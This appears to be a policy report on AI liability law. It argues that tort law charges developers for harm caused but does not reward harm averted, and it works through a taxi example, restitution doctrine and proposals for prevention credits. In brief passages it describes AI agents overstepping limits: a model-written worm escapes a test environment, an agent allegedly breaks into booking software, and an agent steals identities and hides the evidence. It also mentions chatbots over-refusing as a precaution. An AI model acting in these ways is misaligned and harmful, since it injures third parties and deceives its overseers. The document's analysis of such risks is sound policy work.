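# Rewarding AI developers for harms averted when liability only counts harms caused

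## What liability makes AI developers pay for, and what it leaves out

Tort law lets people who have been injured sue whoever caused the injury and recover money for their loss. If an AI system injures someone, a court may order the company that developed it to pay damages, and that prospect gives the company a reason to make the system safer. But tort law doesn't reward the company when its system prevents an injury. The person who would have been hurt owes the company nothing and usually never learns of the danger.

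Caused harm is harm that would not have happened without the AI system, while averted harm is harm that would have happened without it but did not. Measuring either one requires a baseline, which is an estimate of how much harm would have occurred without the system or the preventive act. A court can start from an injured person and work backwards when harm was caused, but it has no injured person to start from when harm was averted.

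### Negligence, strict liability and defective products

Under negligence, the default rule in the United States, people must pay for harm they cause only if they failed to take reasonable care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that this rule already covers AI developers, because everyone owes a duty of reasonable care to anyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, with or without a contract. In one of the paper's examples, a company's researchers prompt a new model to write a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages millions of machines. The machines' owners would have to show that the company failed to take a reasonable precaution, and a court would judge that by precedent, expert opinion, safety statutes and common practice in the industry.

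Strict liability requires defendants to pay for harm they cause, no matter how careful they were. American courts apply it to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that frontier AI development could conceivably be added, but courts are reluctant to add activities, and they typically stop applying the rule to a dangerous object once it has left its maker's possession.

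Product liability, the law on defective goods, mixes the two standards in a way that varies by state. Whether it applies to AI depends on whether software counts as a product. In 2024, according to van der Merwe and colleagues, software usually didn't count unless it came inside a physical product. That has begun to change. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a suit over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a minor's suicide. The court held that the app could be a product and let a claim about its design proceed.

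The choice between these rules matters because courts consider only a narrow set of questions under negligence. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025), a law professor at the University of Houston, gives the example of an SUV driver who runs over a pedestrian. The court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth the risk to other people or whether a lighter car would have done. Weil expects courts to treat AI the same way, checking whether a company used established safety practices but not whether it should have built such a system in the first place. Weil sees this as a reason to prefer strict liability, since a lot of risk escapes scrutiny. But courts applying negligence also don't add up an activity's total benefit.

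### Externalities, and three ways to prevent harm

An externality is a cost or benefit to other people that they are neither paid for nor pay for. Pollution is the textbook negative example. The economic case for liability is that it makes those who create negative externalities pay for them. Weil points out that harmed users already have some leverage, because they can switch to a competitor or demand compensation. A third party, meaning someone affected by a product who neither sells nor buys it, has no such leverage. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports a small case from Australia involving a third party. A man wanted a place in a full fitness class, and his AI agent allegedly broke into the booking software and gave him somebody else's.

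Weil argues that under strict liability, developers bear the full social cost of what they do and so invest in precautions until the next one would cost more than it saves. This seems right about costs, but benefits can be external too. A developer that bears all of the costs and collects only part of the benefits will turn down some projects that would have left people better off. Weil thinks worries about chilled innovation are overstated, since an AI industry as valuable as its enthusiasts expect will attract investment even after it pays for its risks. That is plausible where buyers pay for most of the benefit, but much less plausible where the benefit goes mainly to people who buy nothing.

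Developers can prevent harm in three quite different ways, and only one of them regularly goes unpaid.

Liability rewards a developer for making its own product less dangerous. Under strict liability, the developer avoids paying damages for each injury the product no longer causes. Under negligence, the reward is less direct, but extra care still lowers both the chance of an accident and the chance that a court will find the developer at fault if one happens.

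A developer can also charge customers for protecting them. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* says the US government's five-star crash ratings made safety a selling point for cars, and argues that chatbot makers could also compete on safety. This works less well when customers cannot see the danger or find it hard to switch.

Finally, a developer can protect third parties from harm from other sources, such as a tired driver, a burglar or an infection. Doing so does not reduce the damages it owes, since it would never have been liable for those injuries, or raise the price it can charge, since the people it protects are not its customers. This kind of prevention is a positive externality, and the rest of this report is mainly about it.

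### The taxi example

Suppose that human-driven taxis in some city would injure 10 bystanders in a year. An AI driving service replaces them and injures 2. Each injury costs $1 million, and the service earns $1 million a year before liability. If the two people whom the AI cars hit are not among the ten whom the taxis would have hit, the service has caused 2 injuries and averted 10. Society comes out ahead by $8 million in injuries plus the $1 million in earnings, or $9 million. (The numbers are invented, and they ignore what taxi drivers lose and what passengers might gain.)

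Under strict liability, the service would owe $2 million in damages and lose $1 million that year, so it would have no reason to operate. The taxis would keep running and causing 10 injuries a year.

That result assumes that nobody pays for the injuries the taxis cause. This could happen because the drivers took reasonable care and so owe nothing under negligence, or because they are judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the full damages owed. If taxi operators did pay for all ten injuries, their fares would have to cover another $10 million. The AI service could charge the same fares, earn $11 million, pay its $2 million and keep $9 million, if passengers accepted the higher price. The harm would then be priced, meaning that someone already pays for it and would save money by avoiding it.

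| Who pays for injuries | Developer earns before liability | Developer pays in damages | Developer's result | Society's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI service pays for all of its injuries; nobody pays for the taxis' injuries | $1 million | $2 million | −$1 million | $9 million |
| The AI service took reasonable care and owes nothing under negligence; nobody pays for the taxis' injuries | $1 million | $0 | $1 million | $9 million |
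| The AI service and the taxis both pay for all of their injuries | $11 million | $2 million | $9 million | $9 million |

The developer's result matches society's only when both sides pay. Under a negligence rule, running the service is profitable, but only barely. If it cost another $1.5 million a year, the developer would stay out, although society would still have gained $7.5 million. A prevention credit is any payment, deduction or legal protection that a developer receives for averting harm, and it is also meant to make the developer's result match society's. If the developer is strictly liable and taxi injuries go uncompensated, a credit of $1 million for each of the 10 averted injuries would turn the developer's $1 million loss into a $9 million gain.

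The example assumes that both victims of the AI service collect damages, but many real victims would not. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that someone whose bank login is stolen may never find out that an AI system was involved, let alone which one. Harm to elections or to public information is hard to express as an injury that a court can compensate. And a company cannot pay out more than it has, so liability is a weaker deterrent against disasters large enough to bankrupt it. If only one of the two bystanders recovered anything, the taxi service would break even. Developers therefore pay for only part of the harm they cause and receive nothing for the harm they avert. These errors push in opposite directions, but I see no reason to expect them to be the same size.

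### The law in December 2026

Several governments are extending what developers pay for. None of the measures below, in its published or reported terms, pays them for averted harm.

In the United States, negligence is still the default rule for AI. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful. Courts consider an activity's usefulness, among other factors, when deciding whether it is abnormally dangerous and therefore subject to strict liability. A good record of averting harm might therefore already help a developer, but only by keeping it under the negligence rule.

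The Trump administration prefers this existing law to new regulation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that safety is best served when "creators are liable for what they build and generate" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). It is uncertain how much of that liability existing law provides. Eastland (2026), in *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on whether the company that developed an agent or the business that deployed it pays when the agent does damage.

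Weil's phishing example shows the gap that some legislators want to close. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent steals identities by email and hides the evidence. The user could not have known. The victims would have to name a specific precaution that the developer should have taken, and there may not be one.

The draft CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct) would make developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, according to Stanciuc. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Of the American proposals, it is the closest to the rule that makes the taxi service unviable. It is still a discussion draft, which Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 7 October 2026 in a statement carried by Targeted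 News Service.

New Jersey's bill A5607 would treat chatbots as consumer products and make providers liable for injuries to users even if they took all reasonable care. Giella (2026), in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*, reports that it cleared one Assembly committee on 19 October and was before the Appropriations Committee in mid-November. The duty is owed to users, so it protects bystanders less. Another New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms that fail to prevent certain harmful conduct, but companies that made reasonable efforts would have a defence, which rewards effort whether or not it averted any harm.

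The US Senate has several proposals in play:

- Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on hacking by AI agents. It would expose developers and operators to civil and criminal liability, as Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports. Developers would be liable if they failed to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, which is closer to negligence than to strict liability.
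- John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a duty of care aimed at catastrophic risks, together with a federal power to block unsafe models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, noted in mid-September that no text had come out.
- The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems. The bill's table of contents, in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, has headings for developers' and deployers' liability for harm and none for harm averted. One route to liability under it is to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, as Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains. That test compares an AI car with a better AI car, and the taxi it replaced does not come into it.

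Other bills would reduce developers' liability, and some of those do reward prevention in a way.

The European Union has gone furthest in legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, covers software, including AI, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. Victims need not prove fault, but the directive compensates only damage from defective products, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. A driving system that injures 2 people where taxis would have injured 10 is not necessarily defective, so the taxi service may owe less under the directive than under strict liability for every injury. The directive also leaves out purely financial losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). But a manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update or a missing security update for as long as it controls the software.

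Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet put its implementing bill before parliament (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). The Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which would have dealt with AI more specifically. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, discussed the gaps this left, including how to divide responsibility between the companies that build, adapt and deploy a system. By late October, lawmakers were split over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

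## Why the law charges for harm but rarely pays for benefit

The lack of payment for averted harm in AI bills is typical of private law, where people who help strangers unasked can rarely charge them for it. This is odd economically, because externalities distort decisions whether they are costs or benefits. The equivalent rule for benefits would be negative liability, which requires people who gain from someone else's action to pay for it. In *Negative Liability*, Dari-Mattiacci (2009) observes that this rule should in theory apply wherever there are positive externalities, but that the legal system has no such general rule.

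*Negative Liability*, a short 1996 note by Hanson, proposes letting people sue for the value of benefits they provide to others. Courts let drivers put other people at risk and pay for accidents afterwards, because a driver can't negotiate in advance with everyone on the road. It can be just as hard to negotiate with the owner of a car that is about to wash away in a flood, so Hanson would let whoever saves the car sue for the value of the help. In another of Hanson's examples, a person sues someone they introduced to their future spouse. That case would be hard to decide, because the court would have to put a price on the marriage and determine whether the couple would have met anyway.

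### The construction example

*Private Production of Public Goods* (Porat 2009) gives the fullest treatment of this puzzle. A landowner is considering a building that would cost 15. It would be worth 10 to the owner and 10 in total to the neighbours. Society would gain 5, but the owner would lose 5 by paying for it alone, so the neighbours would have to contribute at least 5 for the owner to break even.

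Suppose ten neighbours would each gain 1, and the owner asks each of them for 0.6. (The split is an added illustration.) All ten would come out ahead by paying. But if one refuses, the owner still collects 5.4, which is enough to build, and the one who refused benefits for free. If two refuse, the owner collects only 4.8 and gives up. This problem is called free-riding, and it affects public goods, which are goods whose producer cannot keep non-payers from enjoying them. In *Why Can't I Sue for Benefits?*, Friedman describes each beneficiary as reasoning that their contribution is wasted if the others give too little and unnecessary if the others give enough.

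Tort law avoids the same difficulty when an activity harms the neighbours. Someone who gains 10 from an activity that does 5 of harm can often go ahead without asking anybody and pay the 5 afterwards. The law of restitution, which makes people hand back or pay for gains they should not keep for free, could similarly let the landowner go ahead and collect payment from the neighbours afterwards, but courts usually refuse. Porat cites *Ulmer v. Farnsworth*, an 1888 Maine case in which a man drained his flooded quarry, which also drained his neighbour's. The court did not make the neighbour contribute.

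### When courts do make people pay for help

There are exceptions, and the best known is professional rescue. In *Cotnam v. Wisdom*, decided in Arkansas in 1907, a doctor operated on an unconscious accident victim and recovered a fee. An amateur who saves a life gets nothing, according to Porat, although someone who saves property in an emergency can recover a reasonable charge. Courts also order payment in some less dramatic situations:

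- One person pays a debt that two people owed jointly.
- Someone pays or improves another person's property by mistake.
- A co-owner pays to maintain a shared property.
- An heir sues on behalf of an estate and increases what the other heirs receive.

In continental Europe, someone who repairs storm damage to an absent neighbour's house can recover the cost (Wonnell 1998, *Unjust Enrichment and Quasi-Contracts*). Rescuers at sea often receive more under the rules of maritime salvage.

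A doctor who treats an unconscious patient recovers the usual fee. The patient owes it even if the operation fails, and owes no more if it saves their life. Wonnell therefore reads the rule as a hypothetical contract, in which courts enforce the bargain that doctor and patient would have struck if the patient had been awake. Courts deny payment to "officious" helpers, who could have asked first and did not. Charging people the full value of a rescue would also push them to take excessive care to avoid needing one. A court that treated an AI developer like this doctor would award it some payment for its work, but not $10 million for averting ten injuries.

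Porat finds that someone who benefits others without an agreement can generally recover payment only under three conditions: an agreement beforehand was impractical, the helper was pursuing its own interests (rescuers are excused from this), and the help protected something the other person already had. The AI driving service from the taxi example fits these conditions well. It could not have bargained with every pedestrian, it operates to earn fares, and it protects people's existing health. But courts and commentators also look for a "community of interests", like that between co-owners or heirs, and a taxi company has no such tie to the pedestrians it avoids injuring.

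Legislatures can also let people collect for benefits by creating a property right. Gordon (2009), in *Trespass-Copyright Parallels and the Harm-Benefit Distinction*, describes copyright and negligence law as partial mirror images, since copyright gives creators a reason to produce benefits and negligence law gives injurers a reason to avoid harm. A developer could similarly patent a safety technique and license it to competitors, but the patent would not help it collect from pedestrians, who don't use the technique.

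### Vetoes and threats

Porat's explanation of the asymmetry begins with what would happen if people neither paid for the harm they caused nor were paid for the benefits they created. Injurers would have no reason to hold back and would inflict huge losses on others for a small gain. On the benefit side, the worst outcome is that some worthwhile things wouldn't get done. This is less reassuring when the worthwhile thing is safety, as with the AI driving service.

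The law lets injurers impose a risk and pay later, but it doesn't let helpers impose a benefit and bill for it. One explanation is that acting first and settling payment later is essential for risky activities but only useful for beneficial ones. If people had an absolute right not to be put at risk without their consent, a company whose activity endangered 1,000 people would need all of them to agree, and any one could hold out for most of the profit. Driving and manufacturing would stop. A helper with 1,000 beneficiaries doesn't need unanimous agreement, because nobody can forbid the help. It may be enough to persuade 900 of them to contribute, or even 500.

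In the construction example, the owner can proceed without five of the ten neighbours if the other five each pay the full 1 that the building is worth to them. If the building instead harmed the neighbours and each had the right to refuse, a single refusal would stop it. Porat concedes that this contrast depends on most people being fairly honest about what they want. If nearly everyone behaves strategically, free-riding stops projects just as vetoes do.

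Friedman attributes the difference to threats. Without a law of nuisance, I could threaten to play loud music every night unless you pay me not to, whether or not I like loud music. There are many easy ways to make a neighbour miserable, so people might waste a great deal of effort on such extortion. The equivalent threat with benefits is to cancel the repainting of my shabby house unless the neighbours chip in. That only works if I was already planning to paint, and to carry it out I would have to go on living in a shabby house. Liability for harm therefore prevents a far more common abuse than negative liability, or payment for benefits, would. This seems right, but Friedman thinks that, bluffing aside, the economic case for charging people for harm is roughly equal to the case for paying them for benefit.

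### Price, proof and repeated payment

A more practical objection is that courts would get the price wrong. Porat reports that Saul Levmore, whose 1985 article *Explaining Restitution* was one of the few earlier attempts at the puzzle, attributed the law's reluctance partly to the difficulty of valuing benefits. Courts misjudge the value of injuries too, but a person who has to pay too much for an unrequested benefit ends up worse off for having been helped. Levmore added that even at the correct price, someone with little money may not have chosen to buy the benefit. A pensioner whose house gains $20,000 in value because of a neighbour's project may not have $20,000 to pay for it.

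Courts' errors in valuing benefits could do damage even if they averaged out to zero. *Consent and Exchange* (Bar-Gill and Bebchuk 2007) models a general restitution rule as a put option, a right to sell at a set price whether or not the other side wants to buy. Suppose a night patrol is worth $100 to the average household, and courts award that amount because they can't observe what each household received. An incompetent firm spends $60 on patrols worth only $20. Nobody would hire it, but under the restitution rule it could patrol anyway, sue for $100 and make $40. A household that expected this would pay up to $80 to keep the firm away. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is the one in the paper. Bad sellers would enter the market to collect such payments, and buyers who valued the service less than average would try to leave it.

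Porat replies that this model assumes the two sides can bargain freely, whereas a duty to pay for benefits is needed only where they can't. This answers only part of the objection, because without bargaining the household can't pay the firm to stay away, but the firm can still patrol and sue. Limiting the award to the firm's costs does more to solve the problem, since a firm that recovers at most its $60 in costs has nothing to gain.

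Dari-Mattiacci attributes the asymmetry to three features of negative liability, which concern intent, incentives and evidence. The restitution cases suggest why intent matters. Courts refuse payment for help meant as a gift, and much help is a by-product of something the helper wanted to do anyway. In Porat's example, a shopping mall may raise the value of nearby homes, but its owner will often build it for the profits alone, so paying for that benefit changes little. Designers of reward schemes therefore ask for additionality, meaning that a reward should go only to prevention that would not have happened otherwise.

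In an earlier version of a paper that Porat summarises, Dari-Mattiacci explains the difference in terms of how often each incentive requires payment. If everybody takes reasonable care, nobody owes anything under negligence, so the threat of damages can work without anyone paying. A reward works only if somebody keeps paying it. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, in a 2013 article, list this first among seven differences between rewards and punishments: rewards are applied when people comply, and punishments when they don't. In practice, there are many negligence suits because people are careless and courts make mistakes. Porat considers it an open empirical question whether there would be more suits over benefits. The contrast is also weaker under strict liability, where careful injurers pay damages too.

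The evidence problem looks harder to solve. An injured person knows roughly what she lost and has a strong incentive to prove it. When a helper sues, the defendants are the ones who know what the help was worth, and it is in their interest to keep quiet.

### Harming and not benefiting

Some legal philosophers deny that it is puzzling for the law to charge for harm but rarely pay for benefit. Hershovitz (2006) argues in *Two Models of Tort (and Takings)* that tort law responds to the harms people inflict on one another, not to costs in general. On this view, there is no reason to expect a matching law for benefits. Hershovitz also finds the economic explanations for the absence of such a law unsatisfying.

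*Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law* (Slavny, 2024) examines Gregory Keating's account of what makes harm special. Keating argues that death, disability and disease take away basic powers that people need whatever they want to do in life. The value of a benefit depends much more on a person's plans. A gift for mathematics, for example, is worth a lot to a future scientist but may be worth little to someone else. Keating concludes that duties not to harm are stronger than duties to benefit, and that adding up costs and benefits on one scale misses this. Slavny is not convinced that this refutes every theory that judges actions by their results. Some can accommodate parts of Keating's view, even if a theory that only maximises wealth cannot.

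Gordon draws a similar distinction without relying on morality. If my apartment burns down, I have to find somewhere to live, deal with contractors and perhaps rebuild my social life in another part of town. Winning the price of an apartment in a lottery wouldn't improve my life nearly as much. Losses cause further problems that gains of the same size don't offset, so it can be rational to care more about losses.

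These arguments show that a loss is worse than a missed gain, but averting harm prevents a loss. A pedestrian whom the AI taxi avoids hitting keeps an unbroken leg and everything that depends on it. If broken legs are especially bad, preventing them should be especially valuable, and both Keating's reasoning and Gordon's would then support rewarding prevention ahead of other benefits, such as a nicer view.

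The remaining reason is the difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it. Most people would say that a driver who breaks someone's leg has wronged that person, but that a company that never launched a safer taxi has not wronged the people it would have protected. This distinction is a good reason not to let pedestrians sue the company for staying out of the market, but it doesn't justify leaving the company unpaid for the injuries it prevents if it enters. It also makes it harder to argue that a company that saves ten people may injure two others without compensating them, but paying the company for the people it saves doesn't require excusing it from liability for those it injures.

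### Porat's Expanded Duty of Restitution

Porat thinks that free-riding does enough damage to justify a limited form of negative liability, and proposes an Expanded Duty of Restitution. Beneficiaries would have to pay for unrequested help under five conditions:

1. The two sides could not realistically have reached an agreement.
2. Courts are unlikely to overvalue the benefit.
3. Enforcing the duty costs less than it gains.
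4. No market mechanism can supply the benefit.
5. The government will not supply it.

Each beneficiary would pay either the value of the benefit they indisputably received or a proportionate share of the reasonable cost of producing it, whichever is lower. In the construction example, the owner and the neighbours benefit equally, so the neighbours would pay half the cost of 15, or 7.5. The last row below adds a case in which the building is worth only 3 to the neighbours but the court believes it is worth 10.

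| What the neighbours pay | Owner's result | Neighbours' result | Society's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so the owner does not build | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Their full benefit of 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Half the cost, 7.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Half the cost, 7.5, but their true benefit is 3 | 2.5 | −4.5 | −2 |

The cap leaves both sides better off when the court is right and limits the damage when it is wrong. It also discourages people from creating risks so they can charge for removing them. Someone who legally raised a risk to others by 10 and then removed it at a cost of 1 could bill them for no more than 1. Porat admits that an owner choosing between two buildings would have no reason to pick the one that does more for the neighbours. Similarly, a developer choosing between two equally expensive safety features would earn no more for the one that averted more harm.

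The duty works best in cases like Porat's example of a security firm. One resident of a neighbourhood of 30 houses hires a patrol after the others fail to agree on one, and crime falls, as do everyone's insurance premiums. It is hard to see how making the others contribute would violate their autonomy if they pay less than they save on premiums. Governments also tax people for public goods they never asked for. In doubtful cases, the beneficiaries could vote in advance, or pay only after selling the property that gained value.

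Porat answers the objection that public goods are the government's job by arguing that private people sometimes know more about what is needed, and that a city may reasonably refuse to spend a tight budget on patrols for a rich neighbourhood. Porat also argues that the duty to pay is not a troubling private tax as long as no one pays more than they gain, and that the state could license the riskier cases. But Porat would leave the decision to government when an activity significantly harms some people while helping others. This responds to Lee Anne Fennell, who argued that letting companies collect for benefits while paying for harms would encourage them to spread risky activities further than necessary. An AI driving service that injures two people and protects ten is close to the case Fennell had in mind.

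The reply on enforcement costs is the weakest. Helpers who pay their own legal costs won't sue over small sums, but taxpayers fund the courts, and defendants who win don't always recover their costs. Porat accepts that even the construction example would fail the test if the benefits were small, varied and spread across thousands of neighbours.

### Millions of strangers

AI developers mostly face that last situation, on a larger scale. If the taxi example took place in a city of a million people who all run the same risk, the $10 million in averted injuries would come to $10 per resident per year. Suing a million people for $10 each would cost a company more than it recovered, and no resident could tell whether he or she was one of the ten spared an injury.

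At this scale, only half of the veto argument holds. It still explains why the law must let a driving service run risks and pay for any harm afterwards, since the service could never get a million people to sign their consent. But a helper can manage with 500 contributors out of 1,000 only if those 500 know they benefit, and people who never learn of the danger won't contribute, however honest they are.

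Levmore's worry about wealth mostly doesn't apply when the amount is only $10 per person. Friedman's argument is a good explanation of why such lawsuits don't exist, because a company can't extort money from strangers by threatening to withdraw protection they don't know they have. But it doesn't weaken the case for a subsidy.

One way to reduce the number of payers would be to collect from insurers. Porat considers businesses the most suitable payers because their gains are monetary and a court can measure them. Ten fewer injuries would reduce insurers' claims, but only to the extent that the insurers cover the losses. If the city has only a few insurers, the developer can negotiate with them directly and doesn't need a court.

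The other way is for the government to pay, which Porat prefers to a duty on neighbours when a mall would not get built otherwise. Taxes already reach a million people and nobody can free-ride by keeping quiet, so government payment avoids the veto, the threats and the cost of suing. It does not remove the three features that Dari-Mattiacci names. A government that rewarded the driving service would still need a baseline to know that the number was ten. It would have to pay again every year, and it might pay for a service that the company would have run for the fares alone.

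## How the asymmetry affects spending on safety

Under strict liability, the lack of a reward for averting harm badly distorts some of the AI driving service's decisions about safety and does not affect others. Before a government pays the company for preventing injuries, it needs to know which decisions the money should change.

### Care, protection and scale

In Shavell's version of the standard economic model of liability (*Liability for Accidents*, 2005), an injurer chooses how much to spend on care each time it does something risky, and how often to do it. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for its care and its accidents. Those are also society's costs, so it gets both decisions right. But in Shavell's model, only the injurer and its customers benefit from the activity. The driving service also benefits bystanders, and it could choose to protect them in other ways, so the model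 needs a third choice.

Suppose the service spends x per ride on care, which leaves a probability p(x) of an accident costing h. It can spend another y per ride on protecting bystanders from dangers it did not create, for example by having its cars sound an alarm when someone else's vehicle is about to hit a pedestrian. This averts harm worth a(y). Each ride also replaces a taxi ride that would have cost bystanders g on average. The service runs z rides, which are worth b(z) in total, and for simplicity it collects all of that in fares. Society's gain is

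b(z) − z[x + p(x)h] + z[a(y) − y] + zg

and the profit of a strictly liable company is

b(z) − z[x + p(x)h] − zy.

The company's profit leaves out a(y) and g, the two kinds of averted harm.

| Choice | Best for society | Best for a strictly liable company |
|---|---|---|
| Care per ride (x) | Spend until another $1 prevents only $1 of caused harm | The same |
| Protective effort per ride (y) | Spend until another $1 averts only $1 of harm from other sources | Spend nothing |
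| Number of rides (z) | Add rides until the last one earns x + p(x)h + y − a(y) − g | Add rides until the last one earns x + p(x)h |

In the taxi example, the service injures two bystanders a year, at $1 million each. Suppose a better sensor would cost $600,000 a year and reduce the injuries to one a year. The company would buy it even without a reward for prevention, because it would save $1 million a year in damages. Suppose the alarm also costs $600,000 a year and also spares one bystander a year. It is worth just as much to society, but the company would not install it because it would get nothing for doing so.

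Strict liability without a reward for averted harms also discourages companies from expanding services that reduce injuries overall. Suppose the service could expand to a suburb where it would earn $300,000 a year, cause $400,000 in injuries and avert $2 million in injuries by replacing taxis. Society would gain $1.9 million, but the company would lose $100,000, so it would not expand. In the original example, it stays out of the whole city for the same reason. The sensor would reduce its annual loss there from $1 million to $600,000, so strict liability would give it the right incentive to buy the sensor if it operated, but it won't operate at a loss.

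The claim that strict liability leads companies to take the right amount of care needs two qualifications. First, a company will spend too little on precautions that also prevent harms it isn't liable for. A camera that prevents one collision by the company's own cars and one by somebody else's is worth $2 million to society but only $1 million to the company, so the company won't buy it for $1.2 million. Second, a company can take too many precautions that make its product less protective, such as having a chatbot refuse to answer a question, because it isn't liable for harms the product would have averted.

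The other qualification concerns safety work that a company pays for once and uses on every ride. If a software fix costs $3 million and saves $10 in damages per ride, it pays for itself after 300,000 rides. A company that runs only 200,000 rides because nobody pays it for averted harm will rightly decide that the fix isn't worth it, though it might have been worth it at the number of rides that would be best for society.

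### When prices already reward prevention

The missing reward matters less if someone already pays for the harm the AI system averts. Suppose taxi operators pay for a share f of the $10 million in injuries they cause each year. Their fares must then bring in another $10f million, so passengers will pay up to $10f million more for the AI service. The developer earns 1 + 10f − 2, in millions of dollars.

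| Share of taxi harm already priced (f) | Developer's result | Society's gain | Averted harm that nobody pays the developer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −$1 million | $9 million | $10 million |
| 0.1 | $0 | $9 million | $9 million |
| 0.5 | $4 million | $9 million | $5 million |
| 1 | $9 million | $9 million | $0 |

The service breaks even if taxi operators have to pay for only a tenth of the harm their taxis cause, so a fairly weak liability system for taxis is enough for the service to launch.

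The last column also shows the correct size of a prevention credit. At f = 0.5, a credit for all $10 million would pay the developer twice for preventing half of the injuries and raise the developer's result to $14 million. The developer would then run the service even if doing so cost another $12 million a year, which would leave society $3 million worse off.

The value of f depends on how often injurers pay and how much of what they owe they can afford. If injured bystanders win compensation from taxi operators in half of all cases, and the operators can pay only 40% of what they owe, f is 0.2 and the AI service earns $1 million. The developer's earnings also depend on who keeps the savings. If passengers bargain for half of them, the developer earns 1 + 5f − 2 (in millions of dollars), breaks even at f = 0.2 and never makes more than $4 million. Competition between AI services would push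 fares down further. The rides would continue because fares would still cover their costs, but the reward for developing the system would shrink.

How much more a developer can charge for protecting its own customers depends on what those customers know about the risks. Shavell shows that when customers know how risky each company's product is, companies take the right amount of care even without liability, because a safer product sells for more. When customers know only the average risk, no company can charge extra for being safer than average, so none takes the extra care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, thinks the market works fairly well for many everyday AI failures. A company whose chatbot stopped inventing facts would win a lot of customers, so companies work hard on the problem whether or not anyone sues them.

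The asymmetry therefore does most of its damage where the averted harm had no price:

- **Disease.** People who infect strangers on a train don't pay for it. An AI system that detected an outbreak early would save money for health insurers and employers, but much of the benefit would go to people who never learned that they had been at risk.
- **Crime.** Burglars and fraudsters rarely compensate their victims. A bank that has to refund stolen money will pay for fraud detection, but if the customers bear the loss, the bank has much less reason to.
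- **Self-harm.** There is usually nobody else to sue, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to pay extra for a chatbot that is better at helping them through it.
- **Judgment-proof injurers.** A driver with no insurance and no savings doesn't pay for the people they hit, and so won't pay more for a car that avoids hitting them.

These categories are rough. A factory owner who pays for workers' injuries will buy an AI system that prevents them, but the same system would be hard to sell to an owner who doesn't pay for injuries.

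### Research that rivals can copy

Even when AI companies pay for all the harm they cause, free-riding can leave safety research underfunded. Suppose five AI companies are strictly liable, and $5 million of research would produce a new way of keeping AI agents from breaking into other people's computers. The method would save each company $2 million in damages, or $10 million in total, but a company that paid for the research alone would have a net loss of $3 million. Its rivals could use the method without paying for the research, by reading the paper or hiring one of the researchers.

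*The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) describes research on safety and alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) as a public good, because many companies can use an idea without using it up, and it is hard to use an idea without revealing it. Although Weil wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI policy, he concludes that it cannot solve the problem alone. He suggests prizes, other subsidies and philanthropy, which a later section examines.

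Liability still helps, because without it none of the five companies would save anything by adopting the method. Weil also argues, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), that strict liability gives companies a reason to look for new ways to reduce risk, whereas under negligence they only have to use established ones. In the example, a company has this reason to pursue any project that costs it less than the $2 million it would save. Projects that cost between $2 million and $10 million are also worth doing, but companies don't do them.

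A company could keep its discovery secret and benefit from having fewer accidents than its rivals. But the other four would then go on causing $8 million in harm that they could have avoided at almost no extra cost.

In Trout's account, this problem is worse for exploratory safety research than for small improvements to established methods. AI companies have put a lot of effort into refining reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers and is central to their products. Research into entirely different ways of building safe systems has large upfront costs, and much of the benefit goes to competitors. Trout strongly suspects that companies do too little of this research.

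There is little direct evidence for this. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts said that safety research should have a higher priority. Fewer respondents said it should have "much more" priority when the survey's examples of safety research included frequent but less serious problems, such as biased decisions. Trout infers that research on catastrophic risks is the most neglected. This is plausible, but the survey measured opinions about priorities, not what another million dollars of research would achieve.

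Two proposals would give companies a financial interest in each other's safety. In one, Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, suggests requiring the leading developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. The mutual would pay the claims of all its members, so it would gain from research that made any of them safer. Trout admits that it would have little reason to fund speculative methods unrelated to its members' current products.

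In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes that if one company caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the others would have to cover the rest, with riskier companies paying more. A company that gave away a good safety tool would then reduce the amount it could expect to pay. It would be rewarded for some of the harm it averted, without anyone having to measure that harm. But this works only if the disaster is big enough to trigger the shared liability and courts would have held the first company liable.

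### Harm that developers don't pay for

The three-choice model assumes that developers pay for all the harm they cause. When they pay for only part of it, they spend too little on care and operate on too large a scale.

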